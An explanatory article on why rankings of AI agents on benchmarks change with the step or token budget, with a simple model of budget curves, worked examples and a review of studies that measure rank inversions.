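# Why rankings of AI agents change with the step budget, and how to report performance as a curve

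## Agents, budgets and what a leaderboard score records

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives a task and outputs an action, such as searching a folder or running a command. The program carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the program ends the run. Companies use agents to repair software, operate desktop applications and search the web. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a check for whether the agent solved it. They publish the results on leaderboards, which rank agents by the share of tasks they solved.

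An agent may keep working indefinitely, so benchmarks end each run at a set limit. An agent that needs 120 actions to fix a bug fails under a limit of 100 and passes under a limit of 150. Agents also differ in how soon their work produces results, so changing the limit can change which of two agents scores higher.

The program that runs the loop is the harness, which many papers call a "scaffold". According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. The harness calls the model, carries out the actions it requests and controls when the loop ends. Anyone who evaluates an agent is therefore evaluating a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains.

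### One short run, counted four ways

Quick, an invented coding agent, has to fix a bug in a Python library. A user has reported that a date function crashes on an empty string. Each row below is one step, which consists of one model call and the action it requests.

| Step | Action | Tokens the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the bug report, search the files for the function | 4,000 |
| 2 | Open the file that contains it | 6,000 |
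| 3 | Edit the function | 8,000 |
| 4 | Run the tests (one fails) | 10,000 |
| 5 | Edit again | 12,000 |
| 6 | Run the tests (all pass) | 14,000 |
| 7 | Submit | 16,000 |

Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers bill by the token. The right-hand column rises because the model does not retain earlier steps, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. In this example, each step adds 2,000 tokens. The model writes 300 of them and the tool returns the rest. *FlowPlan* (2026) describes the same pattern in coding agents generally.

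Over the run's 7 steps, the model reads 70,000 tokens and writes 2,100. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the run costs about 16 cents. If a model call takes ten seconds and a test run takes thirty, Quick finishes in a little over two minutes. Steps, tokens, dollars and time all measure the same run, but they don't convert into one another at a fixed rate.

Real runs are usually longer. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a bug in astropy, an astronomy library. The agent planned in step 1, read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the bug in step 10, and wrote another test script for debugging in step 17. It ran tests in steps 23 and 28 and finished with a summary in step 31. A harness with a 25-step limit would have ended the run before the agent submitted anything.

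The same model's runs on all 500 tasks of the benchmark give a rough idea of how agents use their steps. Setup and exploration took about 40% of them, editing and debugging 34%, testing 17%, and finishing up the rest. A limit at a third of an agent's usual run length would therefore tend to stop it while it is still reading code. The usual length also isn't very stable. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every task, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used thirty times as many tokens as another on the same task.

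A budget is the amount of a resource (steps, tool calls, tokens, dollars or time) that an agent may use on one task. A cap is a budget that the harness enforces by ending the run.

### Why benchmarks set caps, and how far the caps differ

The simplest reason for a cap is that agents get stuck without detecting it. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to make Bing the default search engine in a browser. Its planning model correctly chose to click the list of search engines, but a second, smaller model, which converted that choice into screen coordinates, kept giving coordinates on the tab bar. The agent went through ten such loops, wasted 72 steps and failed when it reached its cap of 100. The worst loop cost $8.47 and took 27 minutes, while the average whole task cost $2.43.

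Tasks that models cannot solve have a similar effect in coding. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight of their models solved with 100 that all eight failed. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks they failed. GPT-5 used under half a million extra, and Kimi-K2 used about two million extra. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is probably because models have no reliable way to recognise a task they cannot solve.

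*EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of a single pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, at several hundred dollars, and that is one of the cheaper agent benchmarks per task. For *Video2World* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build interactive worlds from video, running nine agents on 222 tasks cost about $9,700 in model fees, with a cap of three hours, $60 and three submissions per task.

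There is no standard cap. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks require matching changes in two or more code repositories, allows 300 steps and $10 per run. At the high end, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) allows between 10 and 60 hours per task. Its "steps" are whole stages of a software project, each with a limit of two to four hours, so "step" can mean different things in different benchmarks.

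Even evaluations that use the same tasks set different caps. On SWE-bench Verified, with the same minimal harness (mini-SWE-agent), *SWE-Touch* (2026) allows 100 steps, while *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allows 250 steps and two hours. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation limits tokens instead, allowing two million new tokens plus 20 million that the provider has already processed and stored.

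A single ranking can also mix entries run with different caps. Abhyankar and colleagues took 16 entries from the leaderboard of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Each had run with a cap of 15, 50 or 100 steps. The best entry, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, scored 41.4% with 50 steps, while GPT-4o scored about 11% with 15. Gemini 2.5 is a newer model and Agent S2 a more elaborate harness, so they surely account for much of the gap, but the table doesn't show how much came from the extra 35 steps.

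The effect of a cap on scores varies a good deal. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder set of coding tasks, began with a cap of $2 and 50 turns. Its maintainers judged that this held the models back and reran the evaluation with 250 turns and no cost limit. GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the tasks in the first results that Scale Labs published and 36.3% in Scale AI's later results. Other settings may also have changed, so the whole 13-point gain can't be attributed to the cap. On OSWorld, by contrast, *OS-Symphony* (2026) reports that Agent S3, running GPT-5, scored 54.1% with 50 steps and 56.6% with 100.

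### What the score records

A leaderboard score is the share of tasks an agent solved with one harness, under one budget cap and by one scoring rule. On SWE-bench, the score is "% Resolved", the percentage of bug reports the agent fixed. Scores are usually reported without these conditions, though changing any of them can change the score.

The harness can change an agent's score substantially. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, Huawei's openJiuwen team (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in their own harness on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the desktop benchmark, and scored 93.5% at 100 steps. Anthropic's entry with the same model and step budget scored 83.4%. That ten-point difference is larger than the gap between first and seventh place on the official leaderboard.

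The harness may not be the only difference, though. The openJiuwen agent's 100 steps include only actions on the graphical interface, such as clicks and typing. Looking at the screen, reading files and running shell commands don't count. The team says this is the rule for entries built on an agent framework. Anthropic's entry is in a different category, so the two 100-step limits may not be equal.

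SWE-bench runs every model on its "Bash Only" leaderboard in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, so the leaderboard compares models. The scoring rule is the condition readers most easily miss. It determines, among other things, whether work left unfinished at the cap can still pass.

Standardising the step cap makes a leaderboard comparison fair only at that cap. If every entry runs with a cap of 100 steps, the scores don't show how the agents would compare at 50.

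The alternative is a budget curve, which plots the share of tasks solved against the budget. For example, a second invented agent, Thorough, reads more of the code than Quick does and writes its own tests before it edits anything. Both agents attempt the same 100 tasks under four different caps.

| Cap (steps) | Quick solves | Thorough solves |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 10 |
| 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 100 | 44 | 54 |
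| 200 | 44 | 60 |

Quick would be ten points ahead on a leaderboard with a 50-step cap and ten points behind on one with a 100-step cap, and both leaderboards would be correct. This is a rank inversion, in which one agent leads another at one budget and trails it at a different one. The crossing point is the budget at which the two curves meet. Drawing straight lines between the measured values gives a crossing point of 75 steps, although the true curves could meet anywhere between 50 and 100.

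Quick's curve also has a plateau between 100 and 200 steps, where more budget adds no solved tasks. Plateaus appear in real measurements too. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on desktop tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 solved close to 14% of them whether its cap was 150, 300 or 500 steps. It used about 95 steps per task on average, so the higher caps probably made no difference to most of its runs.

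### The 2024 case for controlling cost

Since the early days of agent benchmarks, critics have complained that a score means little without what the agent cost to run. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, July 2024) was the first widely read paper to argue this.

A language model's output varies from one call to the next, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. If a task comes with a way to check the answer, a developer can keep trying until the check passes. "AI Agents That Matter" gives the example of AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming problems. AlphaCode solved close to none of the problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million, counting a problem as solved if any of its ten best answers was correct. According to the paper, there is "seemingly no limit" to the amount of computation that can raise accuracy.

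To find out how much this mattered in practice, Kapoor and colleagues reran three published agents with elaborate designs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These agents debugged their own code, explored alternative solutions or wrote reflections on what had gone wrong. The researchers compared them with some deliberately simple baselines. One, "warming", called the model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests supplied with the problem.

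Warming did not differ significantly in accuracy from the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more to run than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. A leaderboard that printed only accuracy would have omitted these cost differences and rewarded any developer willing to pay for more attempts. The proposed remedy was to plot accuracy against cost and look for agents that no rival beats on both.

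The argument is strongest where retrying works, which requires a way to check each attempt. The study used a version of HumanEval that supplied example tests for every problem, which many real tasks lack. It also left open whether the elaborate designs might justify their cost on harder work such as SWE-bench. Later evidence from SWE-bench Verified does not show accuracy rising steadily with spending. When Bai and colleagues ranked four runs of the same agent on the same task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. This ranking differs from a budget curve. A run often gets expensive because it is going badly, so its cost gives little evidence of how the agent would have done with a larger or smaller budget.

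The question here is whether two agents keep the same order when the budget changes. Some leaderboards now print a cost beside each score, but this doesn't settle the question because it records only what the agents spent under a single cap. In tests by Chen and colleagues with a cap of 300 steps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 90 of the 171 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 86. DeepSeek averaged 153 steps per task and Claude 29. A cap of 100 steps would cut off many of DeepSeek's runs and probably few of Claude's, so DeepSeek would be unlikely to keep its four-task lead. A tight dollar cap would instead favor DeepSeek, whose runs cost $0.29 on average, compared with $0.52 for Claude's.

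## How an agent that leads with a large budget can trail with a small one

An agent's score under a cap depends on how many tasks it can solve at all and on how many of those it finishes in time. Let R be the share of tasks the agent would solve if it had as many steps as it wanted. Let F(b) be the share of those tasks that it solves within b steps. Its score with a budget of b steps is then

S(b) = R × F(b)

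F rises from zero towards one as the budget grows, so the budget curve climbs from zero and levels off at R. F determines how soon the curve levels off.

Suppose agent A has a higher R than agent B. B still leads at budget b if R_B × F_B(b) is larger than R_A × F_A(b), which is the same as

F_A(b) / F_B(b) < R_B / R_A

If A can solve 70% of the tasks and B 50%, the right-hand side is 0.71, so A trails at every budget where its F is less than 71% of B's. The ranking can therefore reverse only if one agent can solve more tasks and the other solves its tasks sooner.

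Quick and Thorough are such a pair. Here are their results on a new set of 100 tasks, most of them shorter than the earlier ones.

| Cap (steps) | Quick solves | Thorough solves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 20 | 42 | 25 |
| 40 | 48 | 50 |
| 80 | 50 | 65 |
| 160 | 50 | 70 |

If neither agent solves anything more after 160 steps, R is 0.50 for Quick and 0.70 for Thorough. At 20 steps, Quick has solved 42 of its 50 solvable tasks, so its F(20) is 0.84. Thorough has solved 25 of its 70, so its F(20) is 0.36. The ratio of Thorough's F(20) to Quick's is 0.43, well below 0.71 (0.50/0.70), so Quick leads. At 40 steps the ratio is 0.74, and Thorough is just ahead.

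Quick leads by 17 tasks at 20 steps and trails by 2 at 40, so interpolation puts the crossing point 17/19 of the way between them. The caps double from row to row, so a logarithmic scale is the natural one to use, and it gives 20 × 2^(17/19), or about 37 steps. Linear interpolation gives 38.

R is always an estimate, because nobody can run an agent forever. Thorough gained five tasks between 80 and 160 steps and might gain a few more by 320. If it did, its R would be higher and its F(20) lower, but their product would still be the 25 tasks in the table.

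### A constant chance per step

The simplest assumption about F is that the agent has the same chance, h, of finishing a solvable task at every step, however many steps it has already taken. The chance that it is still unfinished after b steps is (1 − h)^b, so

F(b) = 1 − (1 − h)^b

With a budget of one step, F is h and the score is R × h. With a very large budget, the score is R. If A has the higher R and B has the higher R × h, B leads at one step and A leads with a very large budget, so their curves must cross. In this model they cross exactly once, because B's lead grows for a while and then shrinks for good.

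The formula comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, where h is called the hazard. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead applied a constant hazard to the chance that an agent fails for each minute a human would need for the task.

Matching the model to the two agents' scores at 20 steps gives an h of 8.8% for Quick and 2.2% for Thorough. R × h is then 0.044 for Quick and 0.015 for Thorough, so the condition for an inversion holds. The rest of the fit is less even:

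| Cap (steps) | Quick, actual | Quick, model | Thorough, actual | Thorough, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 14 |
| 20 | 42 | 42 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 41 |
| 80 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 58 |
| 160 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 68 |

The model's predictions for Quick are within one task of the actual results at every budget. For Thorough, it predicts too many early successes and too few later ones, and it puts the crossing point at 56 steps instead of 37. Thorough reads code before it edits anything, so its chance of finishing is close to zero in the first few steps and much higher later.

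Long tasks produce the same slow start. *Gym-Anything* (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash on long desktop tasks under caps from 50 to 2,000 steps. It passed 2.0% of them with 50 steps, 2.5% with 100, 6.5% with 200 and 11.5% with 2,000. If 11.5% is the plateau, a constant chance of success per step that fits the 50-step result would give about 3.7% at 100 steps, not 2.5%. The paper's explanation is that most of these tasks can't be done in under 100 steps.

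Differences in difficulty between tasks distort the curve in the other direction. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance per step of finishing each task in one half of the set and a 2% chance in the other half. Its average chance at the first step is 11%. After 20 steps it has finished nearly all the easy tasks, and its average chance on the remaining tasks is about 2.3%. The agent appears to be slowing down, although its chance on each task never changed.

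In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves a similar result for the failure curves that Ord studied. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, but some tasks were harder than others. A standard fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, where 1 means a constant hazard and a lower value means a falling hazard. So a curve that rises fast and then flattens is not by itself evidence that the agent gets worse as its run goes on.

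The constant-chance model can produce an inversion with only two numbers per agent, but it is a poor guide to where the curves cross, so finding that point requires measuring the curves.

### Behaviours that shape the curve

Reading code before editing it delays every success, which lowers F at small budgets, but it may also raise R. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from intermediate points of their runs to find the step at which each task was lost. In 35 of 47 runs, that step came at or before the agent's first edit, and it was usually an ordinary reading step. The agents seem to have settled on a wrong idea of the problem before they changed any code. More careful exploration might have helped, but this doesn't show that longer exploration would.

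Deeper exploration doesn't always improve performance. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared four methods of training agents that answer questions by searching. With up to 32 turns available, agents trained with Search-R1 and IGPO averaged about eight searches, and those trained with GiGPO and Tree-GRPO about four. A limit below eight turns noticeably hurt the agents that searched more and hardly affected the others. But eight searches were almost always enough for these questions, so deeper search had little room to improve scores on this benchmark.

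**Checking finished work and submitting late.** Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. This shows when a correct fix first existed and how long the agent went on afterwards. Two of their models on SWE-bench Verified look a lot like Quick and Thorough:

| | Qwen3-Coder | Laguna-XS.2 |
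|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 43.8% | 56.0% |
| First edit (median step) | 30 | 36 |
| First correct fix (median step) | 30 | 38 |
| Agent stops (median step) | 48 | 95 |

Laguna starts editing only six steps later than Qwen but stops 47 steps later. Most of the difference comes after Laguna has a correct fix. It spends 59% of its remaining steps on verification, such as running tests, and 29% on further exploration. Some of this is reasonable, since the agent can't see the hidden tests and has to check for itself that the fix works.

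Late submission could easily reverse the ranking of these two models. Half of Laguna's successful runs lasted 95 steps or more. If the harness had stopped both agents at 95 steps and used completion-only scoring, which counts a run only if the agent submitted a correct answer before the cap, Laguna would have scored about 28%. Qwen, whose cap was already 100 steps, would have kept nearly all of its 43.8%. Stopped-state scoring, which grades whatever exists at the cap, would remove most of Laguna's loss, because half of its successful runs already had a correct answer by step 38.

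This estimate assumes that the lower cap would not have changed how either agent acted. Laguna also had a larger cap (250 steps) and twice the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so its 12-point lead may not be due to the model alone.

When an agent stops depends partly on its training. *Back to Basics* (2026) trained a web agent on short exercises, and its median run on the WebArena-Lite benchmark then lasted 8 steps. When the researchers removed the final "done" step from the training examples, the agent used its full 40-action budget in 96% of runs. It solved 22.5% of the tasks, compared with 20.3% for the version that stopped early, a difference that could easily be chance.

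**Agents differ in how much they think within a step.** One may reason at length and then run a single script, while another takes many short steps. A cap on steps favors the first agent, while a cap on tokens may favor the second. Extra reasoning can also raise R, but how much depends on the model. In *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger reasoning budget raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of workflow tasks passed on all three attempts by 23.6 points, and GPT-5.4's by at most 3.7.

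More reasoning doesn't reliably mean fewer steps, either. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) varied the reasoning effort of Claude models on 23 tasks in QuPath, a program for analyzing microscope images. One task took a 16-step script at medium effort but 100 steps of clicking through the interface at high effort. Five tasks failed at medium effort but succeeded at maximum, and five did the reverse. Each task had only one run per setting, so some of these changes are probably luck.

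Good recovery from errors can improve both R and F. *OS-Symphony* includes a module that reviews the run so far and warns the agent when it is repeating itself or has gone off course. Without the module, GPT-5 Mini's success rate on OSWorld fell from 58.1% to 54.4%, and its average run grew from 15.2 steps to 18.5. But the module also raised token use from 535,000 to about 900,000, so the simpler version might score higher under a tight token cap.

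Recovering from mistakes also takes steps. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) tested an agent that moves objects around a simulated environment. The agent scored 51.5% with a cap of 30 steps and 60.0% with a cap of 50. According to the paper, it often ran out of steps before it had placed every object, especially when an early mistake forced it to try another approach. An agent that makes few mistakes needs fewer steps for recovery. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had a high success rate but the weakest recovery score of the agents compared.

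### Why a curve can fall

Some measured curves go down as the budget grows, which a curve of the form R × F(b) can never do, because F keeps counting a task as solved once it has been solved.

Under completion-only scoring, if the agent isn't told the cap, raising it can't turn a success into a failure, because the run is the same up to submission, which ends it. The agent's score can really fall as the cap rises only under stopped-state scoring or if the agent behaves differently because it knows it has more steps. The score can also appear to fall by chance when researchers run the agent afresh at each cap.

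For stopped-state scoring, the formula needs a second term:

S(b) = G(b) − L(b)

G(b) is the share of tasks on which the agent's work has been correct at some point within b steps. L(b) is the share on which it was correct earlier but is no longer correct at step b. The agent's success rate at step b is G(b) − L(b). G never falls, so the success curve falls wherever L grows faster than G.

Across the settings that Cim and colleagues studied, between 1% and 8% of the agent runs that reached a correct fix later broke it and ended unsolved. More runs broke the fix and then repaired it, including 31% of Laguna's on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Such a run would fail if its step budget ran out between the break and the repair.

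*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs in which a coding agent edited the right functions but still produced a wrong fix. In 97 of them, an earlier edit had come close to the reference solution before the agent overwrote or damaged it. In five, the agent had written the exact reference solution and then destroyed it.

Later changes can also help. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Done, But Still Working* that agents differ in whether the changes they make after their tests pass repair more fixes than they break. DeepSeek V4 Flash's changes broke more than they repaired.

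#### PC Agent-E

The best-known falling curve is that of PC Agent-E, a computer-use agent. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) trained it from an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and tested both models on 141 Windows tasks.

| Cap (steps) | PC Agent-E | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 26.9% | 11.3% |
| 30 | 36.0% | 14.9% |
| 50 | 31.4% | 11.9% |

He and colleagues attribute the drop at 50 steps mainly to agents failing to recognize that they were done. An agent would complete the task, carry on, and undo or disrupt the result. The researchers trace this to the training data, which started from 312 human demonstrations. Over 90% of these had 15 steps or fewer, so the model was trained on few long runs and had little guidance on when to stop.

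The account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the base model's score also fell, since that model had never been trained on those demonstrations. He et al. also don't report how many runs ended this way. PC Agent-E dropped by six or seven tasks out of 141, and a score of 36% on 141 tasks has a standard error of about four points, so some of the drop could be noise.

Even so, a fall this large can change a ranking. At 30 steps, PC Agent-E was ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 32.6%. If Claude had kept that score at 50 steps, it would have moved ahead of PC Agent-E.

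Other desktop agents have had similar trouble with stopping. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) describes one that had to add a sheet to an Excel file. It added the sheet but failed to declare the task done and kept adding more. Errors in deciding when to stop, including stopping too early, accounted for 19.1% of the attempts that completed a task only partly.

#### Losing track

Long runs give an agent more chances to get stuck or go off task. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) distinguishes stalls, in which the agent keeps repeating equivalent actions, from silent drift, in which each action looks sensible but the agent is no longer doing what the user asked. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes an extreme stall, in which a research agent spent 71 turns announcing that it would search, ran one search on turn 72, and produced 28 more empty turns before its budget ran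 out. A stall only keeps the performance curve flat, but drift can lower it if the agent goes back and changes work that was already right.

The growing context may be part of the cause. Zhao gave two open models a synthetic task with checkable steps, then doubled the number of steps. In all four experiments, accuracy fell on the early steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the drop. However, these were reasoning tests rather than agent runs, and Kim and colleagues found one form of self-inflicted damage that did not depend on run length.

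#### Newer evidence

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 with a memory aid on 165 web tasks. The benchmark's automatic grader passed 49 tasks (29.7%) with a cap of 15 steps but only 43 (26.1%) with a cap of 25. This result superficially resembles PC Agent-E's.

Reviewers then checked the failed runs by hand and found correct results that the grader had rejected, often because of the answer's formatting. The corrected counts were 58 and 57, so grading errors had caused nearly all of the fall. When the agent also received written guidance for the tasks, its corrected count rose slightly with the larger cap, from 61 to 63. Each setting had only one run per task, and Gan and colleagues caution that the two caps are not directly comparable.

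Other recent declines are small. The object-moving agent in *Learning from Trials and Errors* went from 60.0% at 50 steps to 59.4% at 100. In *ESI-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in simulated rooms, Gemini 3.1's curve flattened at around 30 steps and dipped slightly after 40. The paper suggests that the agent was revisiting old views, collecting conflicting evidence and putting off its answer. These results suggest that a large fall like PC Agent-E's is possible but not typical, so it makes sense to check the grader before blaming the agent for one.

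### Telling truncation from decline

An agent can trail a rival because the step limit cut it off before it finished, or because it kept going and spoiled its work. More steps would help in the first case, and stopping earlier would help in the second.

At 20 steps, Thorough trails because the cap cuts its runs short. It has solved 25 tasks and would solve 45 more if it could continue, so a higher cap restores its lead. Suppose instead that Thorough broke 20 of its 65 finished tasks between 80 and 160 steps and solved nothing new. Raising the cap from 80 to 160 would then lower its score to 45, and Quick would lead again with 50. The remedy would be to stop earlier, or to save copies of the work at promising points and submit the best one.

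Kim and colleagues tried the saved-copy approach on the five fixes that had matched the reference solution, and all five passed the benchmark's tests. They knew which copies to pick because they had the reference. A real agent would have to choose using only its own tests, which can be wrong.

Recording how each run ended is a good way to detect truncation. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) raised the cap on tool calls from 10 to 30 for an agent that answers questions from a database. The number of questions cut off fell from 62 to 3 in a set of 148, and from 118 to 11 in a set of 258. Accuracy on both sets rose sharply over the same range and then levelled off.

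*Odysseys* (2026) has an even clearer case. Claude Opus 4.6 earned a perfect score on 44.5% of the paper's hard web tasks with a cap of 100 steps and on 76.5% with a cap of 200. Its efficiency score was nearly the same at both caps, which suggests that it was still doing useful work after step 100. At the higher cap, 14.5% of runs still ran out of steps. More steps would not change the runs that ended on their own, so R can be at most 91%, the sum of the successes and the runs that hit the cap.

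That limit is optimistic, because many runs that hit a cap would have failed anyway. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, tested small open models on OSWorld with caps of 15, 50 and 100 steps. Success hardly changed for most of the models. They broke down failures by type for one model, and found that fewer of its runs stalled at the higher caps but more ended with the agent wrongly declaring success. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research tasks, raising the cap from 5 to 10 tool calls sharply reduced the number of runs cut off and raised success. Raising it from 10 to 15 changed little, so the remaining failures mostly had causes other than the cap.

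To detect decline, researchers can look for tasks that the agent solved under a smaller cap but failed under a larger one, and check whether a correct result existed partway through the longer run. Gan and colleagues similarly checked 40 failed runs that had used all 25 steps. At their best point, these runs had completed 56% of the task on average. None had ever completed all of it, so the agent had not spoiled a finished result in any of them.

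Some agents fail because they stop too soon, so raising the step cap doesn't help them. *Gym-Anything* added a second agent that reviewed the first one's work and pointed out what was missing. The pass rate rose from 11.5% to 14.0% under the same cap of 2,000 steps.

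## Where rankings have changed with the budget, and where they have not

Few studies have run the same models under several budgets and compared the rankings. The most detailed one tested models that answer questions in a single call, without tools. There is less evidence on agents, and it is more mixed.

### Single answers under a token cap

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (sizes in billions of parameters). Each model answered 1,319 grade-school math problems (GSM8K), 500 competition math problems (MATH-500) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They answered every question under seven caps on answer length, doubling from 64 tokens to 4,096, for a total of 56,476 answers. An answer cut off before it reached a result counted as wrong.

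These models were not agents. Each wrote one answer and stopped, so the results concern tokens within a single call and not steps.

The table shows which model came first at four of the caps. An asterisk marks a lead over the second-placed model that is statistically significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, which is based on the questions that only one of the two models got right.

| Questions | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
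|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 70B, 62.4%* | GPT-OSS, 79.2% | GPT-OSS, 92.3%* | GPT-OSS, 94.9%* |
| MATH-500 | Llama 70B, 21.3%* | Llama 70B, 49.4%* | Llama 70B, 63.3%* | GPT-OSS, 70.8% |
| GPQA | Llama 8B, 7.1% | Llama 8B, 21.2%* | Llama 70B, 40.9%* | GPT-OSS, 51.0% |

The ranking on GSM8K clearly reversed as the token budget grew. Llama 70B led GPT-OSS by 13.8 points at 256 tokens but was about 15 points behind by 1,024. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts the crossing point near 460 tokens. Llama 70B levelled off at about 78% and GPT-OSS at about 95%, but at 256 tokens Llama 70B had already reached 80% of its final score and GPT-OSS only 51%. The same combination of a faster rise and a lower final score lets Quick lead Thorough at small budgets.

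The other two sets give weaker evidence of a reversal. On MATH-500, Llama 70B's leads at the three smaller caps are significant, but GPT-OSS's lead at 4,096 tokens is not (p = 0.11). On GPQA, GPT-OSS finished ahead of Llama 70B by one point, or two questions. Llama 8B's lead at 512 tokens is barely significant, and it is one of twelve comparisons. Llama 8B also scored 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The paper's abstract states that rankings reverse on all three sets with p < 0.01, but these comparisons do not support that.

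If the late swaps on MATH-500 and GPQA are real, the same two models cross at about 460 tokens on easy questions and somewhere above 1,024 on hard ones. This makes sense because harder questions usually need longer answers. A second experiment suggests that crossing points don't carry over between task sets. Guedes de Souza and Panisson trained a program on the two math sets to choose the best model for each question, then tested it on GPQA. It scored 22.9% when it took the token cap into account and 24.2% when it did not.

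#### Unfinished answers

On GPQA, even a 4,096-token limit cut off 59.7% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 0.5% of Llama 70B's. A ranking inversion could therefore come mainly from differences in answer length rather than in how well the models reason.

To check this, Guedes de Souza and Panisson repeated the comparison using only the questions that all four models had finished. GPT-OSS stayed ahead of Qwen3 at 4,096 tokens on GSM8K (95.9% against 93.2%) and on GPQA (85.9% against 64.8%, though on only 71 questions). On MATH-500, GPT-OSS led with 71.0% on all questions because it completed more of its answers, but Qwen3 led with 86.7% on the questions that every model had finished.

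The paper gives these results only for the largest cap. Llama 70B's lead at 256 tokens could therefore come entirely from writing shorter answers. It is still the better choice for someone limited to 256 tokens, but its lead there doesn't show that it is better at math.

The study also reports that models sometimes got a question wrong under a higher token cap after getting it right under a lower one. It counts 1,193 such cases in which the model finished both answers, and attributes them to "overthinking". This explanation is doubtful because the prompts didn't mention the cap, and the researchers set the models to always choose the most likely next token. An answer that fits within 512 tokens should therefore be word for word the same with a cap of 4,096.

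A more likely cause is that the services running the models don't always give the same output for the same input. Llama 8B, which accounted for 712 of the cases, ran on three services. Each model answered each question only once per cap, so this variation is another reason to ignore leads of a point or two.

### Agents whose order changed

*DeepStress* (2026) tests agents that answer questions by searching through documents. Each agent could make up to 100 tool calls, and the researchers then recalculated the results for smaller caps. All the agents tended to answer more questions correctly as the cap rose, but some improved faster than others. The ranking became reasonably stable only after about 50 calls, and models with high reasoning settings kept improving after that. A leaderboard with a cap of 10 or 20 calls would probably have ranked some of these agents differently.

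A second score in the same benchmark gives partial credit to an agent that declines to answer, or runs out of calls, when the documents are unreliable. Rankings by this score were already informative at around 10 calls. An agent loses less by running out of calls under this score, which may be why the order settles with fewer calls.

Like the estimate for Laguna, these recalculated results are based on the assumption that a smaller cap would not change how an agent acts. But an agent told it has 10 calls left may stop searching and answer.

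#### SceneActBench

*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven configurations of ten commercial models, all in the same harness, as agents working in Blender, a 3D modeling program. The agents see pictures or video frames and have to do one of five tasks: arrange furniture, find where the camera stood, animate the moving parts of an object, build a room from nothing, or reproduce a moving scene. The overall score is the average of the five task scores.

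The main ranking used caps of 30 to 80 steps, depending on the task. In a separate analysis, the researchers scored saved states of the work at caps from 10 to 150 steps, using the same cap for every task. Over that range, the configurations' overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, and their order changed. The researchers plot the curves, but they don't name the pairs that swap in the text or test whether any of the swaps is larger than chance would produce.

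Much of the change may come from one task, finding the camera. Scores on it rose by 51.3 points on average, but the gain ranged from 15.7 to 79.2 points across configurations. Each task makes up a fifth of the overall score, so this task alone could move two configurations by up to 12.7 points relative to each other, more than the 11.6 points between first and last place in the main ranking. Scores for animating the parts of an object hardly depended on the cap, with changes between −3.0 and +6.1 points.

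The top three scores in the main ranking are also too close for a change in their order to mean much. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 50.2, Claude Opus 4.6 48.9, and GPT-5.4 at medium effort 48.7. When Zhao and colleagues repeatedly redrew the test cases at random, Doubao came first in only 64% of the draws. Each configuration attempted each case only once, so variation between runs adds more uncertainty.

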